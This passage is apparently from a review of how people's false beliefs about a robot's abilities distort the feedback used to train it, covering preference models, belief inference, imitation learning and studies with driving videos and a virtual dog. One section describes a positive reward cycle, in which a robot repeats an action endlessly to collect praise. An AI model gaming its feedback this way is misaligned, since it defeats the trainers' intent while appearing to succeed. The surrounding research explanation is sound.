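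This limit assumes that there are enough labels to show how the judge ranks the actions, and that the robot then takes the top-ranked action in every situation. The limit is also loose. In the example above, the overconfident judge valued the risky action at +0.8 instead of −0.2, an error of a full point, but the robot lost only 0.2. For long tasks the limit guarantees little, because a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies $\delta$ by 100.

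The limit also depends on which belief counts as ideal. Several beliefs can lead to the best policy, since only the order of the actions matters. Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0. A judge who values them at 1 and 0.98 will train the robot perfectly, so this belief counts as ideal under the definition. A second judge who values them at 1 and 1.02 differs from the first by only 0.04, but the second judge's robot takes the wrong action and loses a point each time. The limit fails if disagreement is measured from the first judge's belief ($\delta = 0.04$), but holds if it is measured from the true values ($\delta = 1.02$). The limit therefore requires the ideal belief to be the true value function of the best policy the robot can learn, not just any belief that produces that policy.

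Real judges will misvalue many actions at once. Dandekar and colleagues apply the same limit to several disagreements, taking $\delta$ as the largest, but this extension can fail when the judge misvalues two actions in opposite directions. Suppose again that two actions are worth 1 and 0, and that the judge underrates the better one by 0.6 and overrates the worse one by 0.6. The judge now values them at 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the wrong one. If the robot makes this choice once and the task ends, it loses 1. Since there is no future to consider, $\gamma$ is 0 and the limit on the loss is only 0.6.

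The limit still fails when the robot faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the same situation returns after every step, with a discount factor of 0.7. If the reward is 0.3 for the better action and −0.7 for the worse one, the actions have values of 1 and 0, provided the robot chooses well afterwards. A robot that always takes the worse action collects a discounted total of −2.33 instead of 1, so it loses 3.33, which exceeds the limit of 2.

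The appendix to the paper explains the discrepancy. Its proof covers only disagreements that would each be enough, alone, to change the robot's choice in the situation where they occur. The limit is correct for those, because an error that can reverse a choice by itself must be at least as large as the better action's lead. In the example, neither error is that large. With only one of the errors, the better action would still be ahead, at either 0.4 to 0 or 1 to 0.6, but the two together reverse the order.

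If the errors can be of any kind, the guaranteed limit on the loss is twice as large. Singh and Yee proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) that if every value is within $\delta$ of the truth, a policy that follows those values loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) restates the result. The limit is 1.2 for the single choice and 4 for the repeated one, and both losses fall within it. The doubled limit is the relevant one for most people who judge a strange robot. Someone who pictures a human arm will probably overrate the robot's touch and underrate its patience, and two modest errors in opposite directions combine into a larger one.

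### A test with simulated judges

Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory in a gridworld, where a simulated agent moves from square to square. Synthetic labellers compared the agent's behaviour, so the researchers could set what each labeller believed. They set the noise in the agent's behaviour to 0 (a perfect agent), 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and also varied how noisy the labeller believed it to be. They used a discount factor of 0.7 and 20 random seeds.

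If the theory describes training well, each agent should do best when the labeller's belief about its noise matches the agent's real noise. This happened at three of the four noise levels. The perfect agent scored 7.92 with a labeller who knew it was perfect, and between 1.71 and 3.49 with labellers who thought it was noisier. Matched beliefs also gave the best result at noise levels of 0.3 and 0.5, though the margin at 0.3 was small.

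At a noise level of 0.1, the result was reversed. The agent scored 1.47 when the labeller knew its exact noise level and 3.11 when the labeller assumed the agent had no noise. In theory, a labeller with no disagreement should cause no loss. Either something the theory leaves out mattered more than the belief, perhaps too few labels or errors in fitting the reward, or the true noise level was not the ideal belief for this agent. The ideal belief is whichever one trains the best policy, so it may sometimes slightly overestimate the robot's abilities. In that case, advising judges to know the robot's true abilities would not be quite right.

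Underrating the agent had the largest effect in these results. When labellers wrongly expected noise from a perfect agent, its score fell by more than half. Low expectations, which might seem prudent to someone who knows nothing about a robot, did harm here. For the two most capable agents, a labeller who assumed perfection did better than one who assumed a noise level of 0.1. The evidence against assuming perfection comes from the two noisier agents, and for one of them a matched belief was only slightly better.

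The experiment shows how false beliefs affect training if labels follow the belief-based formula. The labellers were programs, so it is not evidence that people's labels follow the formula. The same paper examines that question separately with driving videos.

### Perfect teachers and limited learners

Imitation learning, in which a teacher shows the robot what to do instead of judging it, is a useful comparison. In many experiments the teacher is a program that can read the exact state of the simulation, so it knows the task as well as any teacher could. If the robot still fails, the teacher's ignorance of the task is not the reason.

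Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, set up a maze in which a narrow path crosses a field of lava. The teacher could tell path from lava, but the student saw both as the same kind of square. When the teacher was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it took the shortcut through the maze, and students that tried to copy it failed. The researchers kept this reward but added a penalty wherever the student would be unlikely to choose the same action as the teacher. They measured the difference between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The teacher then learned to walk round the maze, and the student reached the goal in every test run.

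The longer route is better for a robot that can't see lava, but a judge who looked only at the map would penalize it as a detour.

The same method also helped on harder tasks, but by less. In one, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars using a forward-facing camera, while its teacher knew where every pillar was. The teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students trained by two common copying methods succeeded only 5% and 8% of the time. With a teacher that allowed for the camera's limited view, the student reached 46%. A version without this allowance reached 38%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the design, and with three training runs each, the difference between the two versions could be chance. The evidence is better for a robot arm that had to open a drawer without blocking its own view of the handle. The allowance raised the student's success rate from 61% to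 88% over five runs, even though every teacher succeeded every time with or without it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, traced such failures to the teacher's habits. Their simulated arm had to fit letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 millimetres to spare. The scripted teacher sometimes paused to let the arm settle. The student had no memory, so when it stopped in the same position, it saw a picture it had learned to associate with holding still and never moved again. The teacher also gripped every peg exactly where it planned, so it never showed how to recover from an off-centre grip, which was the student's usual mistake. Adding off-centre grips, along with other changes, raised the student's successes from 13 to 34 in 80 test runs. The researchers then shortened the pauses, had the teacher let go of each peg sooner and made its corrections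 consistent with its demonstrations. The official task score rose from 0.44 to 0.82, with the same network and 32% more data. Because they changed several things at once, the effect of each change is unknown.

All these teachers gave demonstrations, which limit a robot to the teacher's own way of doing the task. A robot that learns from judgements tries out different actions and discovers some of what it can't do without help. These teachers are therefore most like judges who approve or reject single movements, and much less like those who judge finished results.

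### Learning about the robot while teaching it

If judges need to know what the robot can do, watching it may not be enough. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on people and robots, using psychological theories of how people learn concepts. They argue that a person must learn the robot's abilities and limits before giving feedback in cases where they might otherwise expect it to learn something its body cannot do, or reject a method that would have worked because it looks strange. Much work on feedback assumes that "you know it when you see it", which they accept for simple cases, such as giving a simulated car negative feedback for leaving the road.

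One of the theories is that people make sense of a new thing by comparing it with a familiar one, and that a robot's appearance influences which comparison they choose. Booth and colleagues give the example of delivery robots that look like small cars but have wheels that can roll in any direction. Passers-by expect them to move like cars and find their actual movements hard to predict. A judge who compares the mug robot's gripper to a hand will likewise expect it to sense when a mug starts to slip.

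The other, the Variation Theory of Learning, is about the examples people see. According to this theory, people grasp what matters in a concept only after they have seen it vary while other things stay the same, and the examples should follow a fixed order. A judge of the mug robot would first watch it clear the same table several times, then watch different policies on that table to see which differences are due to the policy. Next, the judge would watch a single policy on different tables to learn how far its abilities extend. Everything would vary at once only in the final stage. Someone who starts with that stage and sees a mug fall cannot tell whether the mug, the table or the policy caused the fall.

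None of the 35 papers followed this order. Most studies of direct feedback started people at the final stage, with the robot's policy changing while they watched. Booth and colleagues also criticise the pairs of clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors, which were hard to compare because the two clips began and ended in different situations. They suggest giving both clips the same start, the same end, or both. A shared ending has a further advantage under the belief-based formula, because the judge's expectations about what comes next are then the same for both clips and cancel out if nothing is random.

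Even accurate examples can leave a false impression. For instance, a robot's maker might show people the furthest points the arm can reach. Booth and colleagues warn that the arm seldom works near those limits, so people would be too cautious about where it will move. They also cite research in which people's first experiences of a robot fixed their opinion of its competence. A judge whose first clip shows the robot dropping a mug may underrate it for the rest of the session.

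This argument is theoretical, and most of its support comes from classroom research. Students learned more when geometry and statistics problems varied in the right ways, and when they compared cases side by side. Booth and colleagues did not test whether judges who follow the recommended order train better robots. They also concede that in all the feedback studies they reviewed, the tasks were easy enough for people to give good feedback after watching briefly. They predict that this will change as tasks become more complex and robots do them less like people do.

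*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) later tested the theories outside robotics. People taught an AI model by labelling examples, and the software showed them slightly altered versions of those examples with the differences lined up. Participants could focus on the differences that mattered, and they refined their definitions of the labels as they worked. The altered examples showed no clear benefit unless the differences were lined up, which fits the advice about comparable clips.

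*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies a more mathematical method to robots. The method assumes that a person watching a robot infers its goals from its behaviour by ruling out every set of priorities under which that behaviour would not have been the best choice. If a robot vacuum cleaner takes a long route away from the furniture, the viewer learns how it weighs distance against the risk of a bump. The method can then pick the demonstrations that rule out the most sets of priorities. But this inference works only if the robot could have taken the shorter route. If the vacuum cleaner went the long way because it can't turn sharply, the viewer will wrongly conclude that it preferred to stay away from the furniture.

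## The view that the learning system should allow for mistaken judges

A family will probably always hold some false beliefs about its mug robot, however much it learns. People throw and catch objects all their lives, yet they tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how an object will fly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite this finding from psychology and add that someone who knew exactly how a machine moves might still plan with a simpler picture of it, because the full calculation is too much to do in the head. A robot in training also keeps changing, so what judges learn about it goes out of date.

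Researchers who take this view want the software to cope with judges' mistakes. It can try to identify a judge's false belief and correct for it, ask questions that the belief doesn't affect, or give the judge's answers less weight. If any of these methods works well enough, a family can train a robot without first taking a course on it.

### Working out what a person believes

Reddy and colleagues studied people who steer a machine rather than judge it. They assume a steering error can make sense from the person's point of view. For example, a driver who brakes too late on ice may have braked at the right moment for a dry road.

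Their method starts with tasks whose goals are given to the software. The person steers, and the software records every action. The method assumes that in situation $s$ the person picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q^b(s,a)}$, where $Q^b$ is again the value of the action under the person's belief $b$. The software then searches for the belief that makes the recorded actions most probable. With that belief, it can help with a new task without being given the goal. It takes the person's command, infers where the person expected it to lead, and carries out the action that really leads there.

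Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three engines to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Without help, they crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The software calculated that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. When it corrected for this, their rate of successful landings rose significantly. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier for anyone. The better landings are therefore only indirect evidence that the software had identified the players' real beliefs.

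The inference can go badly wrong if it relies on a single task. If someone always steers towards the same flag, every action fits the belief that all actions lead to that flag. Reddy and colleagues therefore recorded each person on several tasks with different goals. They also tried ruling out beliefs in outcomes that no available action could produce. In simulations, more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate, and the restriction helped when the beliefs being inferred were not too far from the truth.

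People who judge household robots pose a harder problem, because the software doesn't know their goals and is using their judgments to learn them. In another simulation, Reddy and colleagues tried an existing method that estimates people's goals and beliefs at the same time. It did better than guessing but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

### Inferring beliefs and wishes together

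Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, address the harder problem, using ratings instead of steering. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. The owner doesn't know about the problem and gives the robot a low rating. Software that assumes the owner understands the robot will try to infer what the owner disliked about the route, even though the route was sensible.

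In their method, called GeReL, the robot first produces some random behaviour and a person rates each example. The software makes a guess at the person's reward function and another at what the person thinks the robot's actions do. From these guesses, it works out how the person would expect the robot to behave, as a probability $p_i$ for each action the robot took. It then predicts the rating of an example with $n$ actions:

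$$\hat{g} = g_{\max}\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

If the top rating is 5 and the person would have given the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is $5 \times \sqrt{0.36} = 3$. The software compares the predictions with the real ratings, adjusts both guesses to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The researchers first tested GeReL on a simulated person who believed a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. GeReL recovered the person's belief and the broad pattern of rewards. When the researchers set the same software to treat the person's belief as correct, it learned rewards that pointed in the opposite direction. The distance between the learned and true rewards was then 26.7, compared with 12.2 for the full method.

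They then recruited people online to rate a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain the robot can hold an umbrella, but it may then spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid and others a plain mobile robot, and both robots performed the same seven demonstrations. After the researchers removed careless responses, 12 people remained for each robot. The researchers had decided that the humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants rated its risk higher, at 3.58 out of 5 against 2.92 for the mobile robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

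From the ratings, GeReL inferred that people thought the humanoid more likely to spill and cared more about keeping it dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that GeReL put two group averages in the right order in a study of 24 people. The researchers knew what the participants believed because they had asked them, and a designer who already suspects a particular false belief can find it more easily by asking.

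### When belief and reward explain the same answers

Different combinations of belief and reward can lead to exactly the same feedback. Suppose the mug robot can put a mug on a high shelf, which is worth 1 if it succeeds, or on a low shelf, which is always worth 0. The clips stop before the mug lands. One judge thinks the robot will usually drop the mug but doesn't much mind if it breaks. Another knows that the robot succeeds 75% of the time but is very attached to the mugs.

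| | Pessimistic judge | Attached judge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the judge expects | 25% | 75% |
| Cost of a broken mug to the judge | 1 | 5 |
| Value the judge gives the high shelf | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of preferring the high shelf | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Real value to the judge (75% success) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

These labels can't distinguish the two judges, no matter how many are collected, but the robot should use the high shelf for the pessimistic judge and the low shelf for the one attached to the mugs. If the software assumes that both judges know the robot, it will treat the pessimist as attached to the mugs too.

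Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that observers cannot work out what someone wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how that person makes decisions. Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies when the process that turns wishes and beliefs into ratings is unknown, whereas GeReL assumes a fixed formula for it. They concede that several combinations of reward and belief can still fit the same ratings, and that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes this worse. Their software chooses among these combinations by assuming in advance which rewards and beliefs are likely. If those assumptions are wrong for a particular judge, the error may never be detectable from the ratings.

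### Asking questions that a false belief does not affect

Asking both judges to compare two attempts can distinguish the pessimistic judge from the attached one. In the first attempt, the robot has put three mugs on the high shelf and broken a fourth. In the second, all four mugs are still on the table, which is worth 0. The first attempt is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to the pessimist and 3 − 5 = −2 to the attached judge, so the pessimist will prefer it with probability 0.88 and the attached judge with probability 0.12. Both attempts are finished, so neither judge has to predict anything. Once the software has learned how much each judge minds a breakage, it can use their earlier labels to infer what they believe.

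In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue that false beliefs about what actions lead to will distort people's demonstrations, which require planning ahead, but will not affect their comparisons of two trajectories (whole runs of behaviour) that have already taken place. A robot that infers that a person may hold such a belief could therefore ask for comparisons. The researchers did not test this particular idea, which follows from their assumption that people compare partial returns.

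Under the belief-based formula in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people comparing clips also judge what would come next, so a false belief can still affect their choice when the clips stop early. A recent trial supports this account for behaviour that people have not seen carried out. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) found that telling people the ground was slippery or stable changed which of two planned routes they preferred. The 211 participants never saw anyone walk the routes, so the result does not contradict Ghosal and colleagues' claim about finished routes.

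Even when both runs are complete, a judge's beliefs can affect the comparison if chance influenced the result. If the mug robot flicks a mug at the shelf and it happens to land upright, a judge who thinks such flicks usually fail may still rate the flick as a bad decision. The argument for comparing finished runs therefore depends on people judging what happened rather than the decision, and a designer may have to word the question so that they do.

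Comparisons have another advantage when people make many mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much the software would learn about the reward function from each kind of feedback. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the simulated person was highly reliable, but less informative when the person was erratic. An erratic demonstrator can choose from many actions, most of which reveal little about what they want. With a comparison, the software picks the two options, so it can make sure that either answer will be useful.

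Finished runs are not always available, though. Early in training, the mug robot may drop nearly everything, so a judge would be comparing one failure with another. And when a judge prefers one complete attempt to another, the software must still infer which of the many movements made it better.

### Giving unreliable answers less weight

If the software can neither identify a false belief nor avoid it, it can still trust the judge less. The usual way is to add a rationality parameter, $\beta$, to the preference formula:

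$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\beta\,[R(B)-R(A)]\right)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the judge answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows the judge picks the better clip more reliably. Many systems set $\beta$ to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted it to each person and each kind of feedback. They gave the person a known reward function, asked for feedback as if this function described what the person wanted, and chose the $\beta$ that made the answers most probable. They then used this value to learn an unknown reward function from new feedback.

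Their simulations showed that overestimating a judge's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. The earlier clips of the mug robot, whose partial returns differed by 1.5, help to explain why. Suppose the judge picks the worse clip by mistake. If the software assumes $\beta = 1$, that choice has a probability of 0.18 under the true reward function, so it is mild evidence against that function. If the software assumes $\beta = 3$, the probability is only 0.011, and one mistake may be enough to make the software reject the true reward function. With $\beta = 0.3$, the probability is 0.39, and the mistake hardly matters. However, the software reaches a conclusion more slowly with a low setting, so it needs more labels.

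In a small study, seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid of coloured squares. The researchers had made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the software learned from the demonstrations. It made little difference to what the software learned from the comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly, but the comparisons were easy because a square's reward depended only on its colour. Fitting $\beta$ helped most when the software could also choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

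Learning systems also have limited tolerance for purely random mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated walking robots and robot arms with several kinds of synthetic labeller. One always chose the better of two segments of behaviour, and another chose the wrong one 10% of the time. Others skipped a pair when neither segment was any good, or called the segments equal when their total rewards were close. The two learning methods they tried, including an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' system, often did poorly with wrong labels but fairly well with skipped pairs or ties. On a four-legged walking robot, labellers that skipped pairs or called ties trained better policies than the one that always chose correctly.

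The researchers also tried label smoothing, in which the software treats every label as slightly uncertain, but it did not solve the problem of wrong labels. In simulations by Najar and colleagues, a robot could make up for the same 10% error rate by training for longer. But the robots in the label-smoothing study had a fixed number of labels to learn from, as most families' robots would.

These results are a good argument for a "can't tell" button, but it may not help much with false beliefs. The synthetic labeller knew the true rewards and used them to decide which pairs to skip. A person who is sure that a secure grasp is about to slip has no reason to skip the pair, and will give the wrong label.

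### When mistakes follow a pattern

The rationality parameter treats mistakes as random noise, but a false belief produces the same mistake repeatedly. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting $\beta$ could make up for this by simulating demonstrators with known biases. Fitting worked well for some of these demonstrators. For those who were both short-sighted and swayed by the most intense moment of an experience, the trained policy lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour when $\beta$ was left at its default, 11% when it was fitted, and 5% when the software was given the exact biases.

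Fitting $\beta$ brought no improvement for optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. This is the bias most like a false belief about a robot. In the simulation, an optimist multiplies the true probability of each outcome by $e^{\tau v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value and $\tau$ is the strength of the optimism, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the mug robot succeeds 75% of the time, with values of 1 for success and −1 for failure, an optimist with $\tau = 1$ expects it to succeed 96% of the time. If the values are 3 and −3, the same person expects success 99.9% of the time. The size of the mistake depends on the outcomes' values, which probably explains why a value of $\beta$ fitted with one reward function carried over poorly to others. When the optimism was very strong, all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally badly, so the software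 could not choose between them.

Yet an optimist can be easier to learn from than someone with accurate beliefs, if the software knows about the optimism. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people crossing slippery ice with a hole in it and rewards in two places. Near the hole, a person who knows the risk moves away from it whichever reward they prefer, so the software learns nothing about their preference from that step. An optimist heads straight for the preferred reward despite the risk, so software that expects optimism can infer the preference from the direction.

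In randomly generated worlds, almost every bias the researchers tried made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. With the longest records of behaviour, the two most helpful biases were false beliefs about what actions lead to. Optimism helped the most, followed by the belief that all the possible results of an action are almost equally likely. The researchers also simulated drivers joining a lane of traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the software learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed about half of what there was to learn about their preferences.

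The same patterns are harmful if the software treats them as noise. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as noisy but otherwise rational, the software's conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to consider a larger one further away. The software infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

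A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this damage. In many cases, software that knew the type of bias but not its strength still learned more than software that assumed noise. But it needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues suggest that modelling people's irrationality is probably easier than making people act rationally, which is perhaps the best argument for this approach. However, they supplied the biases themselves, and their simulated people acted instead of judging. A designer would not be told what false beliefs a family has about its robot's gripper, and those beliefs may not fit any type the designer thought of.

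### Learning from a few experts

Another option is to collect judgements from a small group of experts and train software to imitate them. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts score recordings of real robot arms from 1 to 10 for success, smoothness, speed and visible collisions. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the recordings identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A plain success label had a correlation of only 0.53 with the experts' average score. A formula combining physical measurements reached 0.78 with weights set by hand and 0.90 with weights tuned to match expert rankings, about the same as the agreement between one expert and the rest (0.91). The researchers also trained a vision-language model, AutoEval, to score recordings from video and a summary of the joint movements. It reached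 0.81 against the experts' scores and 0.84 against the tuned formula, but only 0.70 when it also had to explain its scores. On tasks and arms that were both new to it, these figures fell to 0.71, 0.75 and 0.54 respectively, so this kind of automated judge also becomes less reliable when the task and robot are unfamiliar. Because the researchers measured its accuracy by agreement with experts, these figures would not reveal a false belief that the experts shared.

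## Whether beliefs about a robot change the feedback people give

The belief-based formula in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* may not describe real people, who might judge only what a clip shows and ignore what the robot could do next. In that case, their false beliefs about the robot would do no harm. Dandekar and colleagues therefore tried to change people's beliefs about a machine to see whether their preferences would change too.

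### The driving videos

The machine was a simulated self-driving car. The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another watched a video in which it drifted across lanes and crashed into obstacles. The third saw no video. Everyone read that their answers would help improve the car, and the two groups that saw a video also wrote down which skills it should learn.

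Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips. In both clips of a pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time and broke no laws, but one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car did it imperfectly. In one pair, the car came up behind a slow driver on a single-lane road. It stayed behind in one clip, and in the other it overtook successfully and got further along the road. Someone who looks only at what happened has a reason to prefer the overtaking, but doubting that the car would get back into its lane next time is a reason to prefer the clip where it waits.

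The study recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks. To pass, they had to strongly prefer normal driving to hitting a guardrail and to running a red light, and say they were extremely confident. The researchers then randomly removed a few people so that each group had 46. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence.

People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe driving. If the videos had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). Dandekar and colleagues class the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). An effect of this size means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will have the stronger preference for the cautious clips about 65% of the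 time, ignoring ties.

Neither the people who saw crashes (p = 0.229) nor those who saw safe driving (p = 0.847) differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Those values suggest that the group without a video fell between the other two, closer to the people who saw safe driving. People may therefore assume by default that a car like this drives fairly well, but the groups were too small to establish this.

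It is less clear whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model, rate how safe the car sounded in people's written answers about its skills, and the ratings were lower after the crashes. But seeing a crash might also make people more wary of risk on the road, whoever is driving. The videos would then have changed what people wanted rather than what they believed about the car. The labels alone don't show which happened, just as they don't show whether a judge thinks the mug robot is clumsy or is attached to the mugs. A fourth group that watched crashes by a different car would have helped separate the two explanations.

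The confidence filter is another weakness. The researchers argue that on online platforms, low confidence often means someone rushed or lost interest. But people rated their confidence after watching the videos, and the videos may have affected which pairs they felt sure about. A training system would also normally use the unsure answers, so the effect on a full set of labels could be smaller.

The researchers chose driving because it is familiar, and most participants had years of experience with it. People who know nothing about a robot arm probably hold weaker beliefs about it, so one video might influence them more. But they may not notice which of two clips shows the riskier movement, and then their opinion of the robot would make little difference to their choice.

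The researchers did not train a car on these labels. A shift in preferences harms the trained policy only if it changes which action ranks highest, and the study does not show how often a small shift would do that.

### The same step, praised or punished

When people score one action at a time, their feedback also depends on how the learner has behaved so far. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

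The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog didn't actually learn anything. It behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback people gave for the first step of that round, when the dog made the same move in all three groups.

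| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward steps that were improvements and punish those that were not. Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

A low opinion of a learner can therefore make feedback either harsher or more lenient. People who had seen the car crash were harder on its bold moves, while people with a bad dog were easier on a mediocre step. The belief-based formula allows for both effects. For a single action, it compares $Q^b(s,a)$, what the judge expects to follow from that action, with $V^b(s)$, what the judge generally expects of the robot in that situation. Low expectations reduce $V^b$, which makes a mediocre action look good by comparison,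 but they also reduce $Q^b$, especially for actions that will need skill later on.

This gives comparisons an advantage over scores. If two clips start in the same situation, the judge's general expectation at the start is the same for both and cancels out. Beliefs about what would happen after each clip do not cancel out, so comparisons would avoid the problem with the dog but not the one with the car.

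### Why a fixed reading of feedback fails

The simplest way to use a person's signals is to treat them as rewards and train the robot to collect as many as possible. Suppose a family praises the mug robot each time it picks up a mug and says nothing when it puts one down. The robot can get unlimited praise by picking up the same mug and putting it down over and over. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, and it has appeared in several experiments with human trainers.

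People seem to intend their feedback as comments on each action rather than as rewards for the learner to maximise. In the two experiments of *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained virtual animals, first by giving feedback on isolated actions and then by teaching learners over time. Their feedback fitted this interpretation better than the reward one.

A method called TAMER avoids the cycle by learning to predict how much a person will approve of each action and choosing the action with the highest predicted approval. However, it assumes that the person's approval of an action stays the same as the robot improves, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls a policy-independent model of feedback. If a trainer gives +10 for a step at first and −18 for the same step a few rounds later, TAMER treats the two signals as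 conflicting measurements of the same value.

Even praise can then make a robot behave worse. MacGlashan and colleagues used the TAMER algorithm to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still when it saw a ball. They gave it many quick rewards, which added up to a strong signal. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for driving. A single reward of 1 is less than it predicted, so it would lower its prediction for staying to, say, 3, and the robot would drive forward because driving now had the higher predicted reward.

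### How COACH reads feedback

COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose instead, treats feedback as a comparison with the robot's current behaviour. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then returns to its current policy $\pi$. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total to expect if it simply keeps to that policy. The difference is called the advantage:

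$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the mug robot can knock a mug over (worth 0), carry it to the shelf by a roundabout route (worth 1) or carry it there directly (worth 2). While the robot nearly always knocks the mug over, $V^\pi$ is close to 0, and the roundabout route has an advantage of about +1. Once the robot nearly always takes the direct route, $V^\pi$ is close to 2, and the roundabout route has an advantage of about −1. A person who first praises the roundabout route and later criticises it is being consistent, because the feedback matches the route's advantage each time.

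The advantage also explains why people might praise a good action less as the robot takes it more often. If the robot takes the direct route half the time and otherwise knocks the mug over, $V^\pi$ is 1 and the direct route has an advantage of 1. If it takes the direct route 90% of the time, $V^\pi$ rises to 1.8 and the advantage falls to 0.2.

COACH uses each signal to adjust the policy directly. Write $\theta$ for the numbers that determine the policy, $\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that the robot chooses action $a$, $f$ for the feedback and $\alpha$ for a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The update is

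$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that increases the action's probability fastest. Praise moves $\theta$ in that direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and stronger feedback moves it further. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones. With this rule, a small reward for staying still always makes staying still more likely.

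If people's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH improves the policy until no small change would make it better. But people in the dog experiment did not give exactly the advantage. A dog that always takes the detour neither gains nor loses by taking it again, so the advantage is 0, yet people gave that step −18.3 on average. If their feedback had matched the advantage, they would have criticized the good dog's step most, but they did not.

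COACH still works if the feedback is $Q^\pi$ minus any amount that is the same for every action in a given situation. A judge who is 18 points too harsh about everything the dog might do will still train it in the right direction on average, although learning may be less steady. A false belief about a robot is more damaging because it affects the feedback on some actions and not others. If a judge overrates picking up two mugs at once, COACH will make that action more likely.

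MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train the TurtleBot, which chose an action about 30 times a second. The software applied each button press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that suits COACH. An untrained person might not give that kind of feedback, and would also have to work out the robot's current policy by watching it.

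### What people assume about a robot they have just met

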